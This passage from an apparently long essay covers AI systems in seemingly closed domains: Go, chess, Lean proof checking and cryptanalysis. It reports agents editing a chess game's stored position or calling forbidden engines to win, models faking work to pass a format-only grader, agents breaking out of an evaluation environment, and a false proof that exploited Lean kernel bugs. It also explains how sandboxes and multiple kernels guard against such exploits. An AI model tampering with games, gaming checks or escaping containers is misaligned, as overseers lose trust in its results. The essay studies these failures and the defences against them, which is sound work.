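| KataGo, December 2023 | More such practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | More such practice | 65,536 | 56% |
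| Retrained KataGo | Nine rounds against attackers | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program | Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows don't measure progress precisely, because the attackers differ and some had much more training than others. More search usually helps the defender. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research, reports that the attacker won only 27% of games against the December 2023 network when KataGo had 65,536 visits. Each defence worked well against attacks the program had already seen but failed against newly trained attackers, most of which found another version of the ring trick. One instead induced KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason.

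The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the networks people use in 2026 may hold up better. But the weakness is still a standard example in the field, and *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) cites the original win rate of over 97%.

A program's playing far better than people on average is therefore weak evidence that a particular strange move is sound. Wang and colleagues call the Go failures entertaining, but warn that similar failures in automated trading or self-driving cars could be disastrous. In Go, nobody needs to know whether a move is sound before allowing it, because the attackers' bizarre play and KataGo's blunders can at most lose a game.

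### When the player can reach the program

Language models working as agents often have much wider access than AlphaGo had, including a command line that lets them read and change files and run programs. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested what such agents would do when told to beat Stockfish, a chess engine much stronger than any human.

TIME reported the study in February 2025. The researchers tested seven models: OpenAI's o1-preview, o1, o3-mini and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview. They ran hundreds of trials with each model between 10 January and 13 February. Each model had a scratchpad for notes, which let the researchers follow its reasoning. The game ran inside a container, a walled-off part of a computer. The models had access to the directory where it ran (Clark, 2025, *Import AI 401*).

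None of the models had a realistic chance of beating Stockfish by playing chess. In one losing game, o1-preview wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then altered the stored position in its own favour, and Stockfish resigned. o1-preview tried to tamper with the game in 37% of its trials and succeeded in 6%. R1 tried in 11% and never succeeded. The other five made no attempt unless the researchers gave them hints, and two of them, o1 and o3-mini, did not tamper at all.

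Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, told TIME that these numbers are approximate because companies change their models without announcing it. o1-preview had tampered more often in early tests, but the researchers left those results out because the rate later fell, possibly after OpenAI tightened its safeguards. R1's rate may be too low, since heavy demand for the model during the study limited its reasoning time. Morris's (2025) summary in *Sore loser*, that AI in a tight game of chess "often resorts to cheating", is too broad, because five of the study's seven models never tried to cheat unprompted.

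The container confined the damage, so nobody outside was harmed. If the domain is everything in the container, isolation held but outcome-only value failed, because the researchers cared how the model came to be recorded as the winner. If they instead defined the outcome as a win by legal moves, a tampered game would not meet the *specification*, the exact statement of what counts as success, and the fault would lie with the program that recorded it as a win. Under either definition, the rules of chess gave no protection, because the model wasn't confined to them.

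A container can also fail. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mentions an incident in which OpenAI's agents, working on an evaluation with reduced safeguards, broke into research infrastructure and then into a separate company. OpenAI named the pursuit of a high score as a contributing factor. The evaluation, though not a board game, was supposed to stay in its own environment, and the methods the agents chose harmed people outside it.

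### Did the models know what was allowed?

Some readers objected that Palisade had given the models an unclear task and then interpreted their behavior in the worst way. In the prompt, Palisade told a model that its task was to win against a powerful chess engine, explained how to submit moves, and invited it to look around before starting. In general instructions, Palisade told it to adapt its plans to what it observed and warned it against commands that might seriously affect the host computer, but didn't mention the game's own files. Someone told to "win" rather than to "play", and given a command line to do it with, might reasonably conclude that ordinary chess wasn't required.

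Defenders of the study replied that the researchers had said openly that they told the models to win, and that the study was about the gap between the wording of an instruction and what the person giving it wants. People also give agents loose instructions at work, such as telling one to get failing software tests to pass and not to stop until they do.

The objection is a good reason not to treat the 37% as a measure of dishonesty. It matters much less for deciding whether the game was closed, because a model that misunderstands the task can do as much damage as one that cheats deliberately. The models could reach the files, and some used that access.

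Later experiments show that the prompt's wording strongly affects how often agents cheat. Phan and colleagues re-ran a more recent chess test whose prompt asked agents to beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms". They replaced this with a request to demonstrate "chess ability with other players", and that change alone sharply reduced cheating. This supports the critics, since an agent asked to beat the best algorithms may well think it is allowed to use one.

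But clearer expectations did not stop every model. In CheatBench's own games, an agent has to win at chess or Go from a favourable position against another model, and a file reveals how to reach a strong game engine. Finding the file doesn't count as cheating, but using the engine does. Phan and colleagues tested nine models in September 2026, with these results:

| Model | Games in which it tried to cheat |
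|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25% |
| Kimi K3 | 34% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% |
| Grok 4.7 | 100% |

The prompt doesn't list what is forbidden. Phan and colleagues compare this to a job interview, where the interviewer expects candidates to do their own work but doesn't name every way of cheating. They also worry that an explicit ban would reveal to a model that someone is checking for the banned behavior. When they added a reminder such as "Don't cheat!" to tasks in the benchmark, cheating often fell substantially but did not disappear.

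A low score isn't a guarantee either, because it shows only that a model did not take the opportunities the researchers planted. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0% in the games but cheated in every trial of several other tasks. The rate can also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. When the researchers switched from each company's own harness to a general one, Muse Spark 1.3's cheating rate in the games rose from 50% to 94% and GPT-6 Astra's from 25% to 57.5%, while Kimi K3's fell. Anyone who approves a model based on such a test would need to repeat it after changing the harness.

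The behaviour also occurs outside games. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, regard Palisade's chess experiment as a toy setting and built eight other settings, including sales, customer service and data entry. In most of these, every frontier model they tested exploited its instructions at least some of the time. In one case, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to summarise an article, but the file was empty. The model read the scoring program, saw that it checked only the format of the answer, and made up a summary. Telling models not to exploit particular features of a task reduced this considerably, but some still did it.

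### Letting the player send only moves

A more dependable way to close a game is to take away the other options. In *Game Arena* (2026), a set of contests between language models, a model playing chess receives the current position and earlier moves as text and has to return one move. The software checks whether the move is legal. If it isn't, the software reports this and prompts the model for another, and a model that keeps sending illegal moves loses. The model doesn't get a list of legal moves, so it has to work them out, but it can choose any legal move, however strange.

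A model limited to this exchange can't edit the stored position or call a chess engine, whatever its prompt says and however hard it tries to win. Checking legality alone would not be enough, because an agent that gets its moves from an engine in CheatBench's chess games may still play only legal moves. A contest like Game Arena's prevents this by giving the model no connection to an engine.

The model may still have ways to affect things outside the game. For example, the program that reads its moves could have a bug that lets an oddly written move do something other than move a piece, just as programs that check proofs can have flaws. But there is much less to inspect in this program than in a whole computer, and the inspector doesn't need to understand the model's chess.

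## Checking a proof: the statement, and the program that accepts it

If every step of a proof follows from the steps before it, the theorem is true, however strange the proof is. A strange Go move is less safe, because it may lose. For most of history, though, people could rely on a proof only if other people had followed it, so a very strange proof was of little use. Computers can now do the checking. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This check usually has far too many steps for people to do themselves.

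The specification here is the theorem's statement, written in a formal language, and the checker is a program that accepts or rejects the proof. The statement may not mean what people think it means, and the program may accept an invalid proof.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant that Leo de Moura introduced in 2013. Hales calls it the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Its users maintain Mathlib, a library of nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. A new proof can cite anything in the library without proving it again.

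Here is a complete theorem in two lines:

```
theorem swap (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A :=
  fun ⟨a, b⟩ => ⟨b, a⟩
```

The first line is the statement that, for any two propositions A and B, if "A and B" is true, then so is "B and A". The second line is the proof. Lean treats a proposition as a type, which is roughly a kind of object, and a proof of the proposition as an object of that type. A proof of "A and B" is an ordered pair of a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof that one thing implies another is a function that turns any proof of the first into a proof of the second. The second line is such a function, which takes the pair ⟨a, b⟩ and returns ⟨b, a⟩.

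The kernel, the small core program that accepts or rejects each proof, checks this as follows:

1. The statement calls for a function that starts from a proof of "A and B". The second line is a function, and its input is a pair, so a must be a proof of A and b a proof of B.
2. The function has to return a pair that starts with a proof of B. It starts with b, which fits.
3. The pair has to end with a proof of A. It ends with a, which fits, so the kernel accepts the theorem.

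If the second line returned ⟨a, b⟩ instead, the kernel would reject it, because a proves A where the statement needs a proof of B.

The encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)* proves the same theorem in two other ways. The first splits the goal into two parts and handles each with a separate command. The second uses only the command "grind", which searches for a proof automatically. A part of Lean called the elaborator runs these commands and turns whatever they find into an object like the function above, and the kernel checks only that object.

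The kernel applies the same fixed rules to each step, whether the step belongs to a textbook argument or to an approach that nobody has tried before, so it doesn't need to recognise the method. A program that checks the legality of chess moves works in much the same way, except that a legal move can still be a mistake, while a proof that a correct kernel accepts is valid.

This assumes that Lean's rules are consistent. Bertrand Russell showed in 1901 that careless reasoning about sets leads to a contradiction, using the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Hales explains that type theory, the kind of logic Lean uses, blocks this by making that construction a syntax error. A 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner gives some further reassurance by showing how to translate ordinary set theory into a logic of Lean's kind, and a version of that logic back into set theory with some extra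 axioms about very large infinite sets.

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line, which would tightly limit how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread out. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude, and written in 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line per second, without sleeping, would take more than six months. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct.

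The certificate answers four questions from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post published eight days before the release on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean.

Someone has to check that the formal statement matches the theorem people have in mind. For the Riemann hypothesis, Mathlib already had a statement vetted by experts in Lean and number theory, so nobody had to trust one that came with the proof. Other theorems are harder to state. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on over 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib lacks. The company Axiom announced a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in an AI-generated library. Xena's writer had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the important definitions.

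One check is whether the code compiles, meaning that Lean processes every file without an error. Dozens of people reported that Alpöge's library compiled, and they all obtained the same exported proof file. Compiling can require powerful hardware. When Anthropic asked Xena's writer to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the writer's machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes.

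Lean lets users change its notation, so a line that looks like the Riemann hypothesis could mean something else in a particular file. To check that Alpöge's library proves the intended statement, the community wrote a separate file that contained only that statement and used only Mathlib. Two independent tools compared this file with the library's theorem, and both found an exact match.

Lean's official kernel accepted the proof, as did several other checkers, some of them written by outside contributors in different programming languages.

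*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check on servers at the University of Waterloo. The release contains five theorems covering the Riemann hypothesis and a generalised form of it. All 175,187 modules (files) compiled, and Lean's kernel accepted every one when Rubinstein replayed them. An independent kernel, nanoda, checked the 1,484,729 declarations (definitions and theorems) that the five theorems depend on and found no errors.

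Rubinstein also listed the axioms, the statements that the proof uses without proving them, and found only Lean's standard three. Roughly, the first says that two propositions are equal if each implies the other, the second lets a proof pick an object from any collection that isn't empty, and the third lets it treat related objects as equal. If Claude had added the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom, it would have appeared on this list.

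On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. All 794 of its modules compiled, and six kernels accepted it. The shorter version is much easier to check, but it has no other benefit for someone who only wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. Sernau also posted a "readable" edition of about 300,000 lines, which suggests that some people care how the proof works.

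### What a certificate leaves out

Many mathematicians also want to understand the proof. The day after certification, Rubinstein posted the second draft of a guide to it, written with the help of three AI systems. The 265-page draft is incomplete. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from a main inequality but doesn't prove that inequality. It reduces the inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses and takes some of what it needs from the Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who had just declared full confidence in the proof, said they looked forward to work that would explain the proof's new ideas.

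In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman accepts claims that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". Writing about a large set of results from OpenAI, Friedman says that a mathematician doesn't really know the results are true until he or she has studied them and been convinced. Hales instead emphasizes the consistency of mathematics and its reliability in support of science. In Hales's view, a certified proof provides most of what matters even if nobody understands it.

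If Friedman is right, the value of a proof depends only partly on the outcome, because a proof that people can follow is worth more than one they can't. But a proof they can't follow lacks a benefit rather than causing harm. Its code remains available, so people can keep simplifying and explaining it.

Lean checks the code of a proof but not the written paper that comes with it, which people usually read to understand the proof. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examine a result about the equations of fluid flow that OpenAI announced in September 2026. The result is that, with a suitable outside force, a solution can "blow up", meaning that some quantity grows without limit in a finite time. They show that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the argument in the accompanying paper.

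Bastounis and colleagues distinguish two tasks that people often confuse. In the first, people have already translated the theorem's statement correctly, and an AI has to find any Lean proof of it. The proof can depart freely from the written argument, because only the statement matters. In the second, the AI has to translate a whole text faithfully, including its reasoning. They prove that no general procedure can do this reliably, because resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, the classic example of a problem that no computer program can always solve. The result covers all possible texts, so experts can still agree on what a particular theorem says. But a Lean proof doesn't show that the accompanying paper is correct unless somebody also compares the two.

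### When the statement is wrong

A faulty statement can be too strong or too weak. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a meaningful statement, but it has no valid proof, so an AI that tried to prove it would waste its time but wouldn't mislead anyone.

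A statement that is too weak is more troublesome, because a proof of it may look like a major result. Paul Erdős left hundreds of mathematical problems, and volunteers have translated many into Lean. The Lean version of number 124 was weaker than what Erdős had meant, but nobody noticed until Aristotle, an AI from the company Harmonic, found a trivial proof, which the kernel correctly accepted.

According to Xena, the best evidence for Axiom's statement about finite simple groups is that Axiom's code proves it. The proof is good evidence against mistakes that make the statement false, but much weaker evidence against mistakes that make it easier to prove, since those help a proof succeed.

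Code can also prove a correct result that isn't the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code attached. According to Xena, 290 of the results came with code, and in around 38 of these (13%) the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main theorems, and Xena's writer suspects that OpenAI published before some of the translations into Lean were finished. The 38 theorems may still be true, but a paper that comes with Lean code doesn't necessarily have a Lean proof of its main theorem.

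People also make this mistake about their own work. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a small website's review of 26 of its own Lean files, using four similar questions. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but thirteen statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved.

The largest survey of such errors, *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026), covers benchmarks, the sets of problems that researchers use to score AI provers. It ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five well-known benchmarks, about 10,000 problems. The checks raised 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases, a computer could certify that something was wrong, for example by finding numbers that disprove the statement. These totals aren't error rates, because many problems appear in several versions and many warnings are false alarms. Half of the 398 come from one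 benchmark, ProverBench, where problem files introduced axioms. If a file assumes what an AI has to prove, the AI can just cite the assumption.

Many of the warnings concern Lean's conventions for arithmetic. Lean gives every calculation an answer, even where ordinary mathematics gives none, so dividing 2 by 0 yields 0. In the natural numbers, 2 − 3 is also 0. A translator who forgets this can write a formula that looks right but means something else.

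Sometimes the problem was wrong before anyone translated it. One ProverBench problem starts from the equation x² + y² − 1 = 4xy and sets u = y − 2x. The claim is that x + u√3 is always a power of 2 + √3. The pair x = 1, y = 4 satisfies the equation, since both sides equal 16, and gives u = 2. Then x + u√3 is 1 + 2√3, which is not a power of 2 + √3. The variables x and u were swapped in the source, and the correct expression, u + x√3, gives 2 + √3 for this pair.

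These faults can raise or lower an AI's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems with certified faults and gave both versions to two AI provers. Neither prover solved any of the faulty versions, which were impossible. One prover solved three of the corrected versions, and the other solved two. In another benchmark, ProofNet, some statements were too weak, and repairing them lowered the provers' scores.

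AI can help find faulty statements, but the models in this study were not dependable. GPT-5.2, now an old model, caught 91% of the known errors in a test set, but only 24% of its warnings were correct, so a person still had to check them. This takes little work for a short statement built from Mathlib's definitions, such as the Riemann hypothesis, and the work doesn't grow with the length or strangeness of the proof.

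### A false proof that passed two checkers

The kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. In July 2026, Lean accepted a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which concerns a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and then repeats with the result. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture says that every positive starting number eventually reaches 1, and nobody has found an exception.

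De Moura (2026) describes the incident in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. On 25 July Ramana Kumar, a specialist in formal verification, published the disproof, produced with AI assistance. It had no visible gaps, and Lean's kernel accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", a statement that can never be true. In ordinary logic, any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so a kernel that accepts a proof of "False" can be made to accept a proof of anything. The disproof relied on nothing specific to the Collatz conjecture. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour of the report.

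The bug was a missing check in the way Lean's kernel handles one complicated kind of definition. Nanoda, a second checker, did make that check and should have caught the problem. But the copy of nanoda that accepted the disproof was a week old and had an unrelated bug, which its developers had already fixed. The part of the disproof that Lean's kernel didn't inspect contained something chosen to get past the old nanoda.

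What the AI had been asked to do matters a great deal, because cheating when someone wants an honest proof is a different problem from helping a person demonstrate a flaw. Neither de Moura nor the release note for the fix, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), reports the instructions. But the release note credits Kumar with discovering the kernel bug and demonstrating how to exploit both bugs together. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post by two specialists named Max and Thomas, supports this. In a comment, Max says that Kumar found the bug and used it "cheekily" to help launch his company, which uses a rival proof checker that he had co-written. Max adds that anyone who reviewed the disproof, including Claude, could see that it was cheating. This points to a deliberate demonstration by a person, although without the instructions nobody outside can be sure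 how much the AI did on its own initiative. Kumar could not rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, wrote on 3 December that he had never seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. He had seen only "publicity stunts" that made an agent look sneaky.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a case that seems to conflict with Breitner's remark. In older versions of Lean, a bug outside the kernel let a certain search command report success even though the kernel had never checked the theorem. At least three published solutions by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an AI trained to prove theorems, passed because of this bug. There is no sign that anyone had asked the model to exploit it. Breitner's remark can still be true, since a model rewarded for accepted proofs may drift towards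 a command that gets them accepted without having any plan to exploit a bug. As with the chess agents, whether the model had such a plan matters little to someone who relies on the result.

The absence of deliberate cases so far is also weak evidence about later models. Some of the chess-playing agents in earlier experiments tampered with their games without being told to, and AI developers now use Lean as a source of reward in training. Max and Thomas have a $256 bet, which Max wins if, within a year of their post, an AI-generated proof of a significant result passes the strictest standard tool, attracts the attention of at least two experienced Lean programmers, and still takes at least 48 hours to be exposed as flawed, whether because of a bug or a subtly wrong statement.

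Max expects this because training by reward has repeatedly produced models that cheat, and because no security is perfect. Thomas agrees that some AI will probably try, but he thinks such tricks are brittle. The false Collatz proof, for example, gave an error when somebody wrote its faulty definition out as ordinary Lean code and fed it back in. An exploit would have to pass every such test that suspicious experts could think of. Thomas admits that he says little about wrong statements in his analysis, and these may be Max's better chance of winning.

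### Keeping the proof away from the checker

A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean compiles it, and these programs can read and change other files on the computer. A proof can therefore affect things outside mathematics. Xena's writer put Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a sandbox because unknown code could in theory delete everything on the machine. A malicious file could also tamper with Lean and make it report success.

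After the Collatz case, some people suggested removing this feature. De Moura disagreed because an attacker could instead write false data into Lean's stored files. He thinks the kernel has to reject bad proofs by itself, in a separate process, whatever the rest of the system has done.

The current remedy is to compile the code inside a sandbox and export the finished proof as plain data, which can't run. The checkers read the exported file outside the sandbox, where the original code can't reach them. An AI can put any argument it likes into the file, but the file can only pass or fail. Game Arena achieves something similar by letting a chess-playing model send only moves.

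The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes four levels of checking:

| Check | What it adds | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Double blue tick in the editor | Finds gaps in the theorem's own proof | Gaps in other theorems that it relies on |
| List of axioms | Finds those gaps, and any extra assumptions | Theorems added without the kernel's approval |
| Replay of the stored proofs | Finds theorems that bypassed the kernel | Corrupted files, or code that changes what the statement means |
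| Comparison with a trusted statement, using several kernels | Finds altered statements, and bugs that only some kernels have | A wrong trusted statement, a bug common to all the kernels, or an escape from the sandbox |

The first is enough for everyday work by honest users. The manual recommends the last one for any proof that might be malicious, and it includes all unreviewed AI-generated proofs among these.

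### Is a second checker worth having?

Lean can send a proof to several kernels because it stores the whole proof as an object. Lawrence Paulson, who has worked for decades on a rival system called Isabelle, thinks storing the proof is a mistake. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), written days after the Collatz affair, he points to a design that Robin Milner developed half a century ago. It lets a program create a theorem only by calling a few trusted functions, each of which applies one rule of logic. Every theorem must therefore come from valid steps, so the program doesn't need to record them.

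Paulson compares storing proofs with towing a spare car everywhere in case the first one breaks down. Stored proofs take up a great deal of memory, and he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. In the Collatz case, the kernel accepted an invalid proof, and an independent checker failed to catch the error too.

Two days later, de Moura reported some evidence on the other side. Daniel Selsam at OpenAI had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel. It found several, and nanoda caught all of them. These bugs came from a deliberate search, not from a false proof that someone had put forward in earnest, so they aren't quite the case Paulson was missing. But they show that a second checker often does catch the kernel's mistakes.

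A second checker adds less protection against an AI that is searching for bugs than against accidental errors. Suppose that each of two checkers wrongly accepts one faulty proof in a thousand. If their errors are unrelated and the faulty proofs arise by accident, both will accept only about one in a million. That figure doesn't apply when an AI searches for a proof that both will accept, because it needs only one that hits a bug in each, as the Collatz disproof did. Extra checkers still make the search harder, particularly if people keep them up to date. Lean's developers now encourage as many as possible, and Breitner counts 36 in a public collection.

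Paulson's other complaint is that Lean's kernel does too much. Mathematicians often define a type of object by listing the ways to build one, as when they say that every natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number. Lean's kernel handles such definitions itself, including the complicated kind behind the Collatz bug. Isabelle derives them from a few basic axioms. This is laborious, but it happens outside the kernel, where a mistake can't produce a contradiction. Breitner has since written a tool that does some of this work for Lean. It rebuilds any of these definitions from five simple ones and proves that the result obeys the right rules.

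### Checkers with proofs of their own

A more ambitious repair is to prove the checker correct. De Moura announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (October 2026) that Lean comes with con-leche, a new kernel with such a proof. Claude wrote both the kernel and its proof under Breitner's close supervision.

The proof interprets everything that con-leche accepts in terms of sets. Each proposition corresponds to a set, and a proof of the proposition corresponds to a member of that set. "False" corresponds to the empty set, so if con-leche accepted a proof of "False", the empty set would have a member, which is impossible. Con-leche therefore can't accept such a proof, provided that set theory is consistent and the computer runs the kernel as written. This rules out the kind of programming mistake behind the Collatz case, and also any contradiction in the part of Lean's logic that con-leche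 accepts. Con-leche is still fast, and checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

Claude wrote con-leche, a program that checks proofs written by AI. Nobody has to trust Claude's reasons for believing that con-leche is correct, because Lean checked the proof. People do have to make sure that the theorem about con-leche is the one they want proved, as with any other theorem.

This check is somewhat circular, because the official kernel checked con-leche's proof, and con-leche was built because that kernel had bugs. A false proof of con-leche's correctness would have to get through one of those bugs. That is unlikely to happen by accident, but it is harder to rule out if an AI were trying to get a false proof accepted. Checking the same proof with kernels written by other people reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

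Con-leche also depends on the compiler that turns its code into a working program, and on the basic software that runs it, either of which might have bugs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and to prove that the translation, called con-ron, follows the same checking method. De Moura thinks it very unlikely that the same bug affects both languages' compilers, so a proof that passes both kernels is well protected. Both kernels accepted the Riemann hypothesis.

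Even then, the manual lists several things people have to take on trust. The sandbox has to be secure, and the tool that compares the statements has to work. No single bug may affect all the kernels. The trusted statement must also be written correctly, because no kernel can detect a mistake in it. If the theorem is about a piece of software, the statement also has to describe that software correctly.

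Size is also becoming a problem. De Moura mentions one Lean project with over 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of more than a billion. He says the current way of running outside checkers can't handle projects that large, and he wants more compact export files and tools that recheck only what has changed. Shorter proofs help too. Rubinstein's run of all six kernels on the 76,000-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis took five hours.

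## Following a result after it leaves the domain

A domain that looks closed can still affect the world outside it. A proof that passes every proof-checking kernel can do harm once people have it, for example by showing them how to break the encryption on a bank's website. It can also change the people who read it, and the machine that found it may have done other things while searching for it.

### Theorems about locks

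Cryptanalysis, the search for ways to break codes, resembles formal proof while the work is under way. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026) calls it uniquely suited to autonomous AI, because its goals are exact and a computer can test an attack immediately. If an AI attacks a key that its operators made, the attack harms nobody, however odd its methods. But a method that breaks the test key may also break keys that other people rely on.

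RSA, a widely used system for encryption and digital signatures, relies on factoring being hard. A key's owner multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product. Anyone who can work out the two primes can sign documents in the owner's name. In November 2026, AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, made 1024-bit RSA keys, an old type about 309 digits long, easier to attack. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports one improvement for forging signatures and another for factoring keys. Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) reports that one forgery takes four billion queries and that DeepMind cut the computation required by a factor of 3.5. If each query is a request to a device that signs with the victim's key, an attacker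 sending a thousand a second would need about 46 days.

Another finding is probably more serious, though outsiders know much less about it. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They had already told the US government, and they are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They say the weaknesses "have always existed", since they lie in the underlying mathematics. The search didn't weaken anyone's encryption, but it gave a few people knowledge that could be used to do so.

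The statement says the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and is meant to withstand future quantum computers. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that nobody has said publicly whether the finding only weakens some current standards or cracks them completely. The Financial Times reported that the finding does not break RSA-2048, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026).

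*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects several other accounts that point to elliptic curves, the main alternative to RSA. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a respected cryptography library, inferred from the algorithms the government had flagged that the finding may be an attack on common 256-bit curves. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one of these curves, P-256, was "broken", but warned that cryptographers use this word differently from most people. Neither account has official confirmation.

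Governments responded before the companies' statement. On 2 December the NSA, the US agency that breaks codes and protects classified networks, and two other agencies said that the discoveries affected some cryptography in use but posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to post-quantum methods (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). Eight technology companies backed the government's advice in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). NIST, which sets civilian standards, promised earlier dates for retiring the older algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish their switch in the first half of 2027.

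Britain's National Cyber Security Centre kept its timetable, under which organisations should move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed the discovery was new and valid. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, and said people shouldn't worry about their bank accounts.

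Withholding the method didn't prevent side effects. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that since at least 30 November, Germany's cybersecurity agency had been reviewing claims that someone had broken RSA-2048. Soghoian worries that organisations will panic and upgrade hastily, which costs more than a planned upgrade and can take important systems down. Other code-breakers also learn from the announcement that there is something to find. The companies reply that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing this research, and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time.

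### An attack that nobody can use

On 30 November Anthropic had published different results, about lattices, the mathematical structures behind several of the new post-quantum standards. These results contributed to the rumours, but the companies say they are unrelated to the secret finding. The main result is a faster way for a quantum computer to solve certain lattice problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, concludes that the new attack needs vastly more computation against the current standards than the best older attacks. Those older attacks are already far beyond practical reach.

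An attack can be faster in theory and slower in practice because the theory concerns what happens as keys grow. Suppose an old attack on a key of size n takes 2<sup>n</sup> steps, and a new one takes 2 to the power of 10 × (log<sub>2</sub> n)<sup>2</sup>. These formulas are invented, but they show the pattern:

| Key size n | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2<sup>256</sup> steps | 2<sup>640</sup> steps |
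| 4,096 | 2<sup>4,096</sup> steps | 2<sup>1,440</sup> steps |

At the smaller size, the new attack is far too slow to be useful. At the larger size, it is the faster of the two attacks, though neither could ever finish. CIRG expects further improvements but can't say whether they will make the real standards easier to break. It recommends continuing the switch to post-quantum methods and choosing the highest security level that each application can support.

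Anthropic's earlier publication, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, also described two attacks that affected no production system. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and the other worked only on a cut-down version of the common cipher AES. So Anthropic published these two attacks, which nobody could use yet, but withheld one that concerns systems in use.

### Two proofs of the same fact

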